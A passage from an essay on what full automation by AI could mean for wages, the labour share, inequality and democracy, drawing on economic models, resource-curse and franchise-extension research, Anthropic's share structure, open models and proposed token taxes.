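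"Collapse" here means a fall to 64% below the starting wage. In the baseline scenario, wages then stay there even as the economy grows by 18% a year, because the basic model leaves out other technological progress. When Korinek and Suh let machines do research as well, wages eventually rise without limit. If they instead add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually fall even under business as usual. They expect faster research to raise living standards and scarce materials to hold back growth later.

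Restrepo's zone without AI would not protect workers' wages in this model. Workers earn today's wages partly because they have tools, and capital earns about three times as much after the collapse, so a carpenter in the zone would have to pay about three times as much to rent a lathe. Carpenters who owned their lathes would be protected, since they could rent them out at the higher price. The problem doesn't come up in Restrepo's starting economy because it contains only people.

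Real workers need land, energy and tools, so Restrepo's guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A large fall in wages seems a serious possibility, especially if automation is quick, though faster research could reverse it. The fall in labour's share of income is much more certain, because both models predict it under full automation as long as capital keeps growing.

### Pay and the labour share

The labour share can fall a long way without making anyone poorer. Suppose wages are 60% of a country's output. If output then grows a hundredfold and every worker earns the same as before, the labour share falls to 0.6%, but nobody has lost any pay. The table compares this with other cases in which the number of workers also stays the same:

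| Output | Pay per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | Today's level | 60% |
| 100 times as high | Unchanged | 0.6% |
| 100 times as high | 10 times as high | 6% |
| Twice as high | Half as high | 15% |

The bottom row has the highest labour share after automation, yet it is the only case in which workers earn less. If pay stayed the same, it would buy far more of anything machines can make cheaply, but less of what they can't make, such as a flat by the sea, because the machines' owners would have about 250 times as much to spend on it.

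The labour share is therefore a poor guide to whether people can live well. It better reflects how much of the economy depends on their work, which matters for political power.

### Whether inequality has to grow

If nearly all income comes from capital, how equal people are depends on who owns the capital. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth becomes ever more concentrated unless wars, reckless heirs or strong redistribution interrupt this. The rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns.

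Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Capital such as hammers was not much use without workers, so when the rich accumulated more of it, its returns fell and wages rose. But they expect him to be right about a fully automated future, because capital will then be productive without workers.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and all capital earned the same return, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Robot factories would have no use for those homes, so company shares would gain much more. Trammell and Patel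 therefore suggest a figure of around 0.95 for income. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Inequality would settle at that level if everyone saved the same share of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and had no large losses. Otherwise it could keep growing. Suppose two families each have $1 million that earns 10% a year. One reinvests all its income and the other spends half. After 50 years, the first has about $117 million and the second about $11.5 million. Today the second family's children could at least earn a salary, but under full automation their work might pay very little.

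Poor countries would also find it harder to catch up with rich ones. They have grown quickly by importing machines and know-how for workers who had little of either, which works only as long as production needs workers.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht agrees that AI could raise capital's share of income but not that the share has to approach 100%. He points out that for the share to get that high while people still earn something, capital has to keep growing forever, and investors will only keep adding to it if it pays. They might want 3% a year for waiting, and AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year as better models come out. A new machine would then have to bring in at least 33% of its price every year, however many machines already existed. If land or something else became scarce and returns fell below that, investment would only replace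 old machines, and capital's share might stop rising at 70% or 80%.

In Korinek and Suh's model, growth depends heavily on how quickly capital loses value. They assume that capital produces half its own value each year and loses 10%, which gives a growth rate of 18%. If it lost 30% instead, their formula would give growth of 8%, and if it lost more than 46%, growth would stop.

Albrecht's objection is strongest for the period before HLMI, when people still do work that machines can't. After that, the labour share would stay at 20% only if growth stopped when machines did four times as much work as people. That could happen, but only if land or energy ran short very early.

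Trammell and Patel's spiral also isn't inevitable, since it assumes no strong redistribution. They recommend a global tax on capital to prevent it, but Albrecht thinks workers would pay much of that tax through lower wages.

### Work that people want people to do

The AI Impacts definition of HLMI excludes tasks in which being human is itself the advantage. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Enough of these jobs could keep human labor scarce and wages growing even when machines could do everything. Chess shows that demand for people can continue after machines outperform them. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and people still watch human grandmasters, though only a small number of players earn a living from the game.

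Such work could pay well even if it made up a tiny part of the economy. Suppose output grows a hundredfold and people spend 1% of their income on things that other people do for them. That 1% would equal all of today's output. Workers now receive about 60% of output, so total pay would be about two-thirds higher than today, even with a labour share of only 1%.

But this assumes that the people with the money want to spend it on human work. If a few thousand families owned nearly everything, they could hardly attend enough concerts or eat in enough restaurants to employ billions of people. Demand for human work would probably be much larger if many people shared the income from the machines.

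People might also care less about having a human do the work than they now think. Restrepo asks whether parents would really keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked empathy. Korinek and Suh similarly argue that human judges would be hard to justify if machines were demonstrably fairer.

This argument is persuasive where people mainly want a result, such as a cure or a fair verdict. It is less persuasive for a wedding singer or a football team, because customers pay to see people perform. Demand for human work could therefore be large in entertainment, hospitality and some kinds of care, but it seems unlikely to sustain most of today's jobs by itself.

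Governments could also reserve jobs for people by law. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that, from year 14 of the baseline scenario, slows automation to the pace that makes wages grow fastest. Wages then keep rising instead of collapsing, but the country eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

### Jobs and pay in 2026

Call centres are an obvious place to look for jobs lost to automation. The forum post *Where will call center workers go* says a call costs $2 to $10 with a person and a few cents with an AI agent. It says automation has been slow mainly because the technology isn't good enough yet, and adds that customers strongly prefer to talk to people. Some companies dismissed their call centre staff and soon had to hire them back.

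Large American companies have cut thousands of customer support jobs at home, but employment in Philippine call centres nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. The publisher promotes outsourcing, and much of that period came before ChatGPT, so this is weak evidence about the effect of AI. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that AI may make it easier to trade labour between countries by reducing language barriers. A company could then use AI to cut jobs in Ohio and move some of the remaining work to Manila.

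AI may be harming young workers first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used US payroll records to study people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. Their employment had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to that of young people in less exposed work, while older workers in the same occupations had mostly kept their jobs. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours. Both results could be right, since a company can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay of its existing staff. But both studies predate today's AI agents, and technology companies had other reasons to hire less, such as higher interest rates.

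**The labour share** of US business output outside farming was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports. In early 2000 it was 63.9%, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). The Commerce Department's measure, pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, fell to 49.6%, and 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

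Hourly pay still rose by 0.7% over the year after inflation, but output per hour rose by 2.4%, so workers got a smaller share of output. AI can't be the main reason for the whole decline in that share since 2000, because for most of that time it couldn't do much office work. GDN Online lists weaker trade unions and globalisation among the causes.

We can't tell from these figures what full automation would do. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, wages rise a little before they collapse, so rising pay now is consistent with either a good or a bad outcome. Christiano compares workers with horses, whose numbers also rose before they collapsed. Railways took over long-distance transport in the nineteenth century, but horses were still needed to carry goods to and from the station, and the number of horses and mules in the United States kept growing until it reached about 26 million around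 1915. Cars, lorries and tractors then took over the remaining work, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left.

Better evidence may come from the first occupations in which machines can do every task. But it will be of little use for predicting wages under human-level machine intelligence as long as people who lose those jobs can move to work that machines can't yet do.

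## Whether political power depends on being needed

Under full automation, workers would almost certainly get a smaller share of income, whatever happened to their pay. The argument that they would also lose political power depends on the historical claim that rulers respect people because they need their work, taxes and military service. No country has ever been able to do without its people, so nobody can test this claim directly. But there is indirect evidence from governments that needed their citizens much less than others did, and from groups that stopped being useful to the powerful while everyone else went on working.

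### States that live on oil

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its people. Under a widely used definition by the economist Hazem Beblawi, it is also a state where only a few people produce this wealth, while the majority only distribute or use it. Drago and Laine's comparison of AI with oil suggests that a fully automated economy would fit that description.

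Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10 (most democratic) and examined whether fuel exports as a share of the economy predicted the score five years later. He allowed for income, religion, membership of the OECD and the country's earlier score. In Kuwait and Nigeria, fuel exports came to about 45% of the economy in the 1990s. Ross estimated that exports on that scale lower a country's score by 1.5 points.

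Exports of food and other farm products, which employ many more people per dollar earned, had no such effect, as we would expect if political power depends on whether the economy needs people. Ross also found that countries which raised more of their revenue by taxing income, profits and goods tended to become more democratic. But allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, so taxes seem to explain only a small part of that effect.

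Oil states may also differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. Researchers can deal with this by comparing each country only with itself over time. When Ross did so, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he reports in a footnote.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's 2011 study, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, relied on such comparisons, using data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight tended to be less democratic when they relied on them more. Nineteen tended to be more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that the data showed no resource curse.

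Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. The table gives the chance that a country would become a democracy in any one year:

| Period | Countries with little or no oil | Countries producing over $100 of oil per person a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, a dictatorship without oil had about a 56% chance of becoming a democracy over those 22 years, compared with about 29% for one with oil. For countries that produced more than $500 of oil per person, the yearly chance was 0.74%.

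Andersen and Ross think the difference appeared because governments took over their oil industries. Until the 1960s, a few foreign companies kept much of the money. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross also point out that Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country comparisons had no control group. Many oil states became a little more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed far more.

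Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they can't prove nationalisation was the cause. They also estimate that oil explains less than 5% of the variation in democracy scores within oil-rich autocracies, a modest effect. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, did not find the post-1980 result robust, while Lall found support for it after filling in missing data statistically. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, suggest that scholars may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier. The evidence is best for the narrow claim that oil helps authoritarian governments survive, which Ross (2015) calls robust.

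If that claim is right, it matters who receives the income. A government that relied on taxes from a few AI companies would resemble an oil state after nationalisation. If the companies kept the money, the government would still have to raise revenue elsewhere, but the companies might become more powerful than the government.

Oil states still need people for almost everything except producing oil. Their soldiers, police officers, teachers and clerks are human and can refuse to work. A government that could replace all of them with machines would depend less on its citizens than any oil state has, so the oil studies may understate the danger from HLMI.

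### Norway and the Gulf

Oil has not visibly harmed democracy in Norway. Norwegian men had the vote by 1898 and women by 1913, long before the first big oil discovery in 1969. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries with weighted averages of similar countries that had no oil shock. Oil reduced democracy in the long run in most of the 12, but not in those that were already highly democratic. Guyana began producing oil only in 2019, and Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that this has not transformed its politics in the way the resource curse predicts.

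This is good news for countries that are democracies when HLMI arrives. Norway shows that a democracy can receive a great deal of money from a resource and remain one, but the Norwegian state never stopped needing its citizens. Fuel exports came to about 13% of the economy in 1995, less than a third of Kuwait's figure, and most adults work and pay high taxes. Norway's example therefore can't show what would happen if nearly all of a country's income came from a resource.

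The Gulf monarchies are closer to that situation. Kuwait's citizens pay no income tax, and most who have jobs work for the state. They elect a parliament, but their material comfort did not give them the power to stop the emir from suspending it in 1976, 1986 and 2024.

The Gulf's rulers have shared a good deal of their oil money, even though they depend little on their citizens' work. When revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, jobs and benefits, and Kuwait gave every citizen about $3,500 and free basic food for more than a year. This counts against the prediction that rulers who don't need people's work will neglect them. But the timing suggests that the rulers were afraid of an uprising, and a ruler with loyal machines would have less to fear. Equatorial Guinea's rulers have been much less generous. Oil made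 the country one of the richest in Africa per head, yet most of its people remained poor under a president who had seized power in 1979.

The Gulf also shows that being needed is not enough to give people leverage. They must be able to refuse together as well. In Qatar, foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population and do nearly all the work in private companies. The country would stop functioning without them, but they can't vote or form trade unions, and the government can deport anyone who causes trouble. British workers were in a similar position during the early industrial revolution. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that wages stagnated between 1790 and 1830 while output per worker rose rapidly. Factories needed workers, but they had little bargaining power, and for much of that time Parliament banned trade unions.

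### Why elites gave people the vote

Most British workers could not vote until late in the nineteenth century, and only people who already had the vote could change that through Parliament. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that Western elites shared power to prevent revolution.

Elites could have tried to buy peace with money instead of extending the vote. Suppose a hungry crowd fills the capital and the king promises cheap bread. The crowd goes home, and a year later, when the danger has passed, he has no reason to keep his promise. The crowd can foresee this, so it won't settle for the promise. If the people get the vote, however, they can help decide the price of bread in later years. On this theory, elites gave away power because nobody would have trusted a smaller concession to last.

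There is some direct evidence of this motive. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's electoral reform of 1832, reportedly said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

A statistical test is difficult because nobody can measure how frightened a government was. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) instead used revolutions in other countries as a sign of the threat. A revolution in France might alarm the king of a neighbouring state and encourage his opponents, even if nothing had changed at home. They studied two samples of European countries between 1820 and 1938. In their summary for Democratic Audit, *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, they report that a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with 75% higher odds of voting reform in neighbouring countries. A 4% chance of reform in a given year would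 rise to about 7%. The link was stronger between countries that were close together or had similar languages.

This supports the theory, but revolutions spread ideas as well as fear. News from Paris in 1848 might have convinced some of the elite that ordinary people deserved the vote. These two effects are hard to separate because ideas also travel most easily between neighbours who can read each other's newspapers.

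The threat of revolution also explains the women's vote less well. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after years of petitions, and its government hardly feared a revolution by women. Men who could already vote had to be willing to share power with people who could not have taken it by force. Moral argument probably mattered a good deal, though women's work was as necessary as men's.

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of such theories, von Knebel (2026) doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind modern democracy, partly because countries where more citizens own guns are not more likely to be democratic. But the finding on gun ownership is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson, because a crowd with very few guns can bring down a government if the soldiers won't shoot.

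If the theory is right, a dictator with an army of obedient machines could refuse reform without risking a revolution. People who can already vote are in a better position, since they don't need the elite to grant them that right. But the same reasoning implies that an elite will tolerate democracy only while getting rid of it would leave them worse off, and machines could make getting rid of it easier.

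### Soldiers, votes and taxes on the rich

In the nineteenth century, railways made it possible to move and supply huge armies. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, a 2014 study by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, traces this change across 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Governments came to need millions of ordinary men to fight, and von Knebel describes the vote as part of what they offered in return. Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that war led to voting reform.

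In Britain, ordinary people gained political power after the state needed them as soldiers. Many of the country's soldiers in the First World War could not vote because they did not meet the property and residence rules. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30, and the electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million. But Russia had conscripted men from all classes since 1874 without giving them a real say in government. In 1917 the tsar lost his throne, partly because soldiers in the capital joined the protesters. A citizen army can force concessions, but a ruler may not make them in time.

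Scheve and Stasavage's *Taxing the Rich* (2016), which covers 20 countries over two centuries, argues that mass warfare also produced the highest taxes on the rich. When governments were drafting poor men to fight, it seemed fair to tax the rich heavily. The top US income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918.

The end of mass armies is a partial test of what happens when governments stop needing people. Onorato and colleagues attribute this shift to precise long-range weapons. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973. Its top income tax rate fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988, but citizens kept their formal rights, including the vote. The tax cuts also had other causes. Governments still needed people as workers and taxpayers, so this history is reassuring only about losing one kind of usefulness at a time.

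Japan's samurai lost their usefulness more completely. Carvalho mentions that their skills became worthless once conscripted peasants with modern rifles could defeat the best swordsmen in the world. In 1873 the government introduced conscription, and in 1876 it replaced the samurai's yearly stipends with bonds and banned them from carrying swords in public. When some samurai rebelled the next year, the conscript army defeated them.

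The samurai were a small minority, so their fate may not tell us much about a whole population. They also received some compensation, and many became officials or army officers because the new state still needed educated people. After HLMI, there would be no such jobs to move to.

### Garfinkel's valley of democracy

*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) combines several of these theories into a forecast. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Many social trends have reversed after roughly two centuries, including the rise of democracy in ancient Greece. Garfinkel thinks that, based on this record alone, nobody should be confident that democracy will last.

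Garfinkel then asks what made the past two centuries unusual. In farming societies, the rich had a great deal to lose from democracy because they owned land, which a new government could easily divide among the poor. Industrialists had less to fear because their wealth was harder to redistribute. Nobody can split a car factory into useful pieces, and its owner could threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also gained from public schools because they needed educated workers. At the same time, resisting democracy became riskier for elites because people in cities could organise protests more easily and strikes did more damage.

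Automation would reverse much of this. Elites would gain nothing from educating workers, and machines could put down protests. Many people would live on welfare payments while others lived on investments they had done nothing recently to earn, so voters might demand more redistribution. Redistribution would also disrupt the economy less, because production would no longer depend on people being willing to work. Garfinkel therefore describes the present as a valley between industrialisation and full automation, when conditions happen to suit democracy. If people and states still exist in a thousand years, he thinks there is about an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live under proper democracy than today.

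This depends partly on whether AI wealth is more like land or like factories. A government can't easily seize an AI model if its owner can copy it to another country within hours, but a data centre can't be moved that way. Von Knebel notes that elites accept democracy more readily when they can move their capital, because the threat to leave keeps taxes low. AI companies with data centres in many countries might therefore have less reason to fear voters than Garfinkel suggests, though their threat to leave would also mean that voters gain less from having the vote.

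Democracy may also have spread because it made countries stronger. Von Knebel cites a study by Acemoglu and colleagues which found that countries become about 20% richer per head after they democratise, and other research suggesting that democracies tend to win the wars they fight. These advantages would disappear under HLMI if they came mainly from educated citizens and willing soldiers. They might last if they came from criticism that stops leaders from making disastrous mistakes, since a dictator with excellent machines can still use them unwisely.

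The long history of dictatorship is also a problem for the argument that political power depends on being needed. Medieval lords needed peasants to grow their food, but peasants had almost no political power. They lived far apart, few of them could read, and a local revolt rarely spread far enough to win. Being needed can't have been enough to produce democracy, so people's growing ability to organise must have mattered too. Some of that ability would survive automation, because unemployed people could still live in cities and talk to each other, but with no labour to withhold, they could only refuse to obey.

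Garfinkel acknowledges that theories of democratisation are hard to confirm. One reader objected that he names several trends that reversed but doesn't count how many lasted. The four-in-five figure is therefore best read as an informed guess. Because it covers the next thousand years, someone could accept it and still expect today's democracies to survive HLMI for several generations.

### People who already live without working

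Millions of retired and disabled people do no paid work, but they keep their votes and receive benefits. This is the best evidence against the idea that political power depends on being needed.

People who receive state benefits can force governments to back down. In July 2024 the British government took winter heating payments away from about ten million pensioners. After a public outcry, it restored most of them within a year. In 2025 it planned large cuts to disability benefits. When more than 120 of its own MPs threatened to vote against them, it dropped the biggest cut but still reduced a health-related payment for most new claimants.

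One explanation is that workers protect people who don't work. A woman of forty may support generous pensions because her mother depends on one and because she expects to need one herself. She may also think her mother earned her pension through decades of work. If these are the main reasons, the example gives little reason for optimism about a future without work. After a few generations, nobody would have working relatives or a record of past contributions, and people who owned the machines would not expect to live on the state allowance themselves.

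The American benefit system gives this explanation some support. In 2025 the average retired worker received nearly $2,000 a month from Social Security, which people qualify for by working. Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are old or disabled, whether or not they have worked, paid an individual a federal maximum of $967 a month. People seem to do better when others believe they have earned their income.

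The other explanation is that retired people vote. Comparing them with children helps separate the two explanations, since children have working relatives and will be needed as workers later, but can't vote. In 2021 the United States greatly expanded its payments to families with children. Congress let the expansion lapse after a year, and child poverty, by the Census Bureau's broader measure, rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 12.4% in 2022. This isn't a clean test, because the expansion was temporary from the start and other pandemic support ended too. But it is hard to imagine Congress letting a similar cut to pensions happen so quietly.

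Votes therefore seem to protect people to some extent even when nobody needs their work. Disabled people's experience also suggests this. In 1977 about 150 disabled activists and their supporters occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks, until the government signed anti-discrimination rules it had delayed for years. Although the protesters had no labour to withhold, they could embarrass a government that had to face voters.

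If nobody had work, people without jobs would be a majority and, unlike pensioners, could win elections without anyone else's sympathy. But they could not count on human judges and police officers to enforce the result, because those jobs would be gone too. Pensioners are therefore good evidence that voters in a working democracy can keep their power without being economically useful, but poor evidence that democracy would survive if nobody were economically useful.

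### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Governments that don't hold free elections still have to worry about unrest. Page's example of facial recognition in China comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues. They combined nearly three million Chinese government contracts with records of more than 9,000 protests and other incidents of unrest. After unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial recognition systems and high-resolution cameras.

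Beraja and colleagues then tested whether the systems reduced unrest. They compared how places responded to weather that normally favours protest, because unrest often dies down by itself and counting protests before and after a purchase could therefore mislead. Such weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than it did elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more new software, including products for commercial customers, so repression and innovation can reinforce each other.

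This is some of the most direct evidence that AI is already weakening a kind of leverage that doesn't depend on work. The study covers mostly local incidents and relies largely on news reports, which may miss protests in the most tightly controlled places. It also can't show whether cameras would stop a nationwide uprising like the one that brought down East Germany's government in 1989. Human police officers still have to arrest the protesters that cameras identify, but HLMI would remove that need.

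### Leverage people still have

In most rich democracies, governments still depend heavily on people who work. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, puts taxes on employment at just over 67% of government revenue in the United States and 46% in Britain. Workers can also still bargain over automation, and two groups have succeeded because employers could not yet replace them. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting after a strike of nearly five months in 2023, and American dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the total ban they had demanded.

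Voters have a different kind of leverage over data centres. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, most of which would restrict construction. They sided against the data centres in nearly every vote, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

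These votes succeeded against some of the richest companies in the world, and they didn't depend on anyone's labour. AI companies would need land, electricity and water even if machines did all the work. Residents who can refuse permission for a building would therefore still have some bargaining power after HLMI.

But a town can refuse only a site within its own borders, and the company may find a more welcoming community in the next county or another country. A state or national government that wanted the tax revenue could also overrule the town.

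## Who owns the machines and whether the gains can be shared

Owning an AI company's machines can mean receiving the profits, voting on how the company is run, or giving the machines their orders. A taxi driver who owns his cab keeps the fares, decides when to sell the car, and drives it himself. In a large AI company, different people do these things, so a plan to share the profits may not change who votes or who gives the orders.

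### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had filed with US regulators in October, describes five kinds of share:

| Class | Holders | Right to profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
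| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, 49.9% in total on most matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few limited matters |

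Members of the public who buy Class A shares get a claim on the profits but almost no control. According to the filing, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each and have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the offer price, the seven pledges are worth about $112 billion in total. The founders together own roughly a tenth of the company, so the pledges would leave them with about 2% of it but would not reduce their control, because they would still have 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Donors can also keep the votes of shares they give away. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, notes that Amodei votes the shares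 of two charities.

The founders' power has some limits. If most of them can't agree, their special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. But a committee of the board can reject the trust's choice for one of those four seats and send the decision to an employee vote, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outsiders can't fully check this balance because the trust's agreement is not public, as loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

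Defenders of such structures usually say they let a company put its mission ahead of quick returns. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) accepts this but adds that a small group will make the decisions about safety, access and acceptable uses. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, Angelo (2026) reports that Amodei has said he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power is concentrating in the industry. Business partners without votes can also influence the company. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which gives Anthropic a reason to grow quickly whatever its trustees prefer.

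None of the five classes gives its holder the right to tell Claude what to do. Staff train the model and write its rules, and they answer to executives, who answer to the board. If machines did the staff's work, an executive could give them orders directly, and the board could step in only if it found out. Profits have the most effect on how well people live, but power depends mostly on who gives the orders, and shareholders are a long way from doing that.

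### Whether open models spread power

Few companies can compete at the frontier. *Position* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Most other countries have to rent advanced chips from the few that have them. The costs keep newcomers out. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to pay roughly $800 billion for computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already control most of the world's AI computing power.

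Anyone can download the weights of some models, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run them independently. In late 2026 the best of these "open" models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best models on sale. Amazon released an American one, Ergo, on 1 December. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. AI companies' unreleased models, such as those behind the year's mathematical proofs, are further ahead.

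Open models and competition spread the gains by lowering prices. Suppose a firm pays a bookkeeper $60,000 a year, and a machine can do the job for $1,000 in electricity and chips. A company with the only such machine could charge $59,000 and keep nearly all the gain. If five companies sell one, or anyone can download it, the price falls towards $1,000, and the firm and its customers keep the difference. Open models also protect users' independence, since nobody else can switch off or secretly alter the copies on their computers.

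*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) gives two reasons why this may not be enough. The best closed models may keep or extend their lead, and people may need capital to use or profit from open ones. The need for capital would matter more under HLMI. Even if both ran the same free model, a family with one suitable computer would have one mechanical worker, while a company with ten million computers would have ten million. Free weights would eliminate the profits from owning a model, but not those from owning chips and power stations.

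Open models therefore do more to spread cheap services than to spread power. They also pose a safety risk, because nobody can recall a model once criminals have downloaded it.

### What a tenth of output would buy

If output rises tenfold, a tenth of it equals everything the economy produces today. In the United States that is about $90,000 a year per person, and the owners of the machines could keep the other nine-tenths.

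The same calculation gives less per person for the world as a whole. World output was about $11,000 per person in 2017, so if it grew tenfold, a tenth of it would give everyone $11,000. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a basic income of $40,000 for everyone on Earth that takes only 5% of world output. They calculate that output would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, or about six doublings, depending on how prices are compared between countries. Six doublings would take 25 years at 18% growth a year, the rate in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, and 85 years at 5%, the rate the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects in rich countries under rapid progress.

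Bostrom and colleagues argue that fast growth strengthens the case for sharing. A basic income today would be small, take a large part of national income and might persuade many people to stop working. In a vastly richer economy that doesn't need their work, it would be large, take only a small part of national income and not reduce production. Even someone who cares only slightly about the poor might then support it. It could matter enormously whether an extremely rich state gives the rest of the world 0.1% or nothing, but it may matter little whether it gives 0.1% or 10%.

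They also argue that sharing the gains across borders is fair. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI bears part of its risk, so she should get a share of any benefits. Most proposals for sharing the gains work through national governments, and her government may have no AI companies to tax.

### Taxes on machines

Governments would need a new source of revenue. *Position* quotes a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of output:

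(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε describes how strongly taxable work shrinks in response to tax. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of output when workers receive 60% of income, 9.5% when they receive 10%, and about 1% when they receive 1%.

A token tax would replace some of this revenue. It adds a percentage to the price of using a model, so at a rate of 10%, the government would collect 10 cents on $1 of use. The company that runs the data centre would check the number of tokens and report the tax due. If it couldn't verify the count, it would apply an average for that kind of model. Auditors would look inside the system only if that failed too. Countries would collect the tax where people use the AI, so Kenya could tax Kenyans' use of an American model. Ordinary profit taxes are easier to avoid, because AI companies can move their patents and software to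 a subsidiary in a low-tax country.

*Position* concedes that the tax might slow innovation, that countries with leading AI companies could block it, and that people who run models on their own computers would escape it, a problem open models would make worse. The tax would also apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging firms from investing in AI. If robots ran a bakery, neither the bakery nor its customers would pay the tax on the AI used to make the bread. Under HLMI, AI would make nearly everything, but people would buy only a little of it directly as tokens. A general sales tax would cover the bread, and a tax on capital would reach owners who save their income instead of spending it, though, as Albrecht objects, workers might bear part of a capital tax until their wages no longer mattered.

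### Funds, shares and promises

Once a government has the money, it can hand out cash, or it can give people some form of ownership. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much control each gives citizens over the capital itself. Applied to profits, votes and orders, their ranking looks like this:

| Proposal | Who gets the income | Who votes the shares | Who commands the machines |
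|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Citizens, while the state keeps paying | Private owners | The companies |
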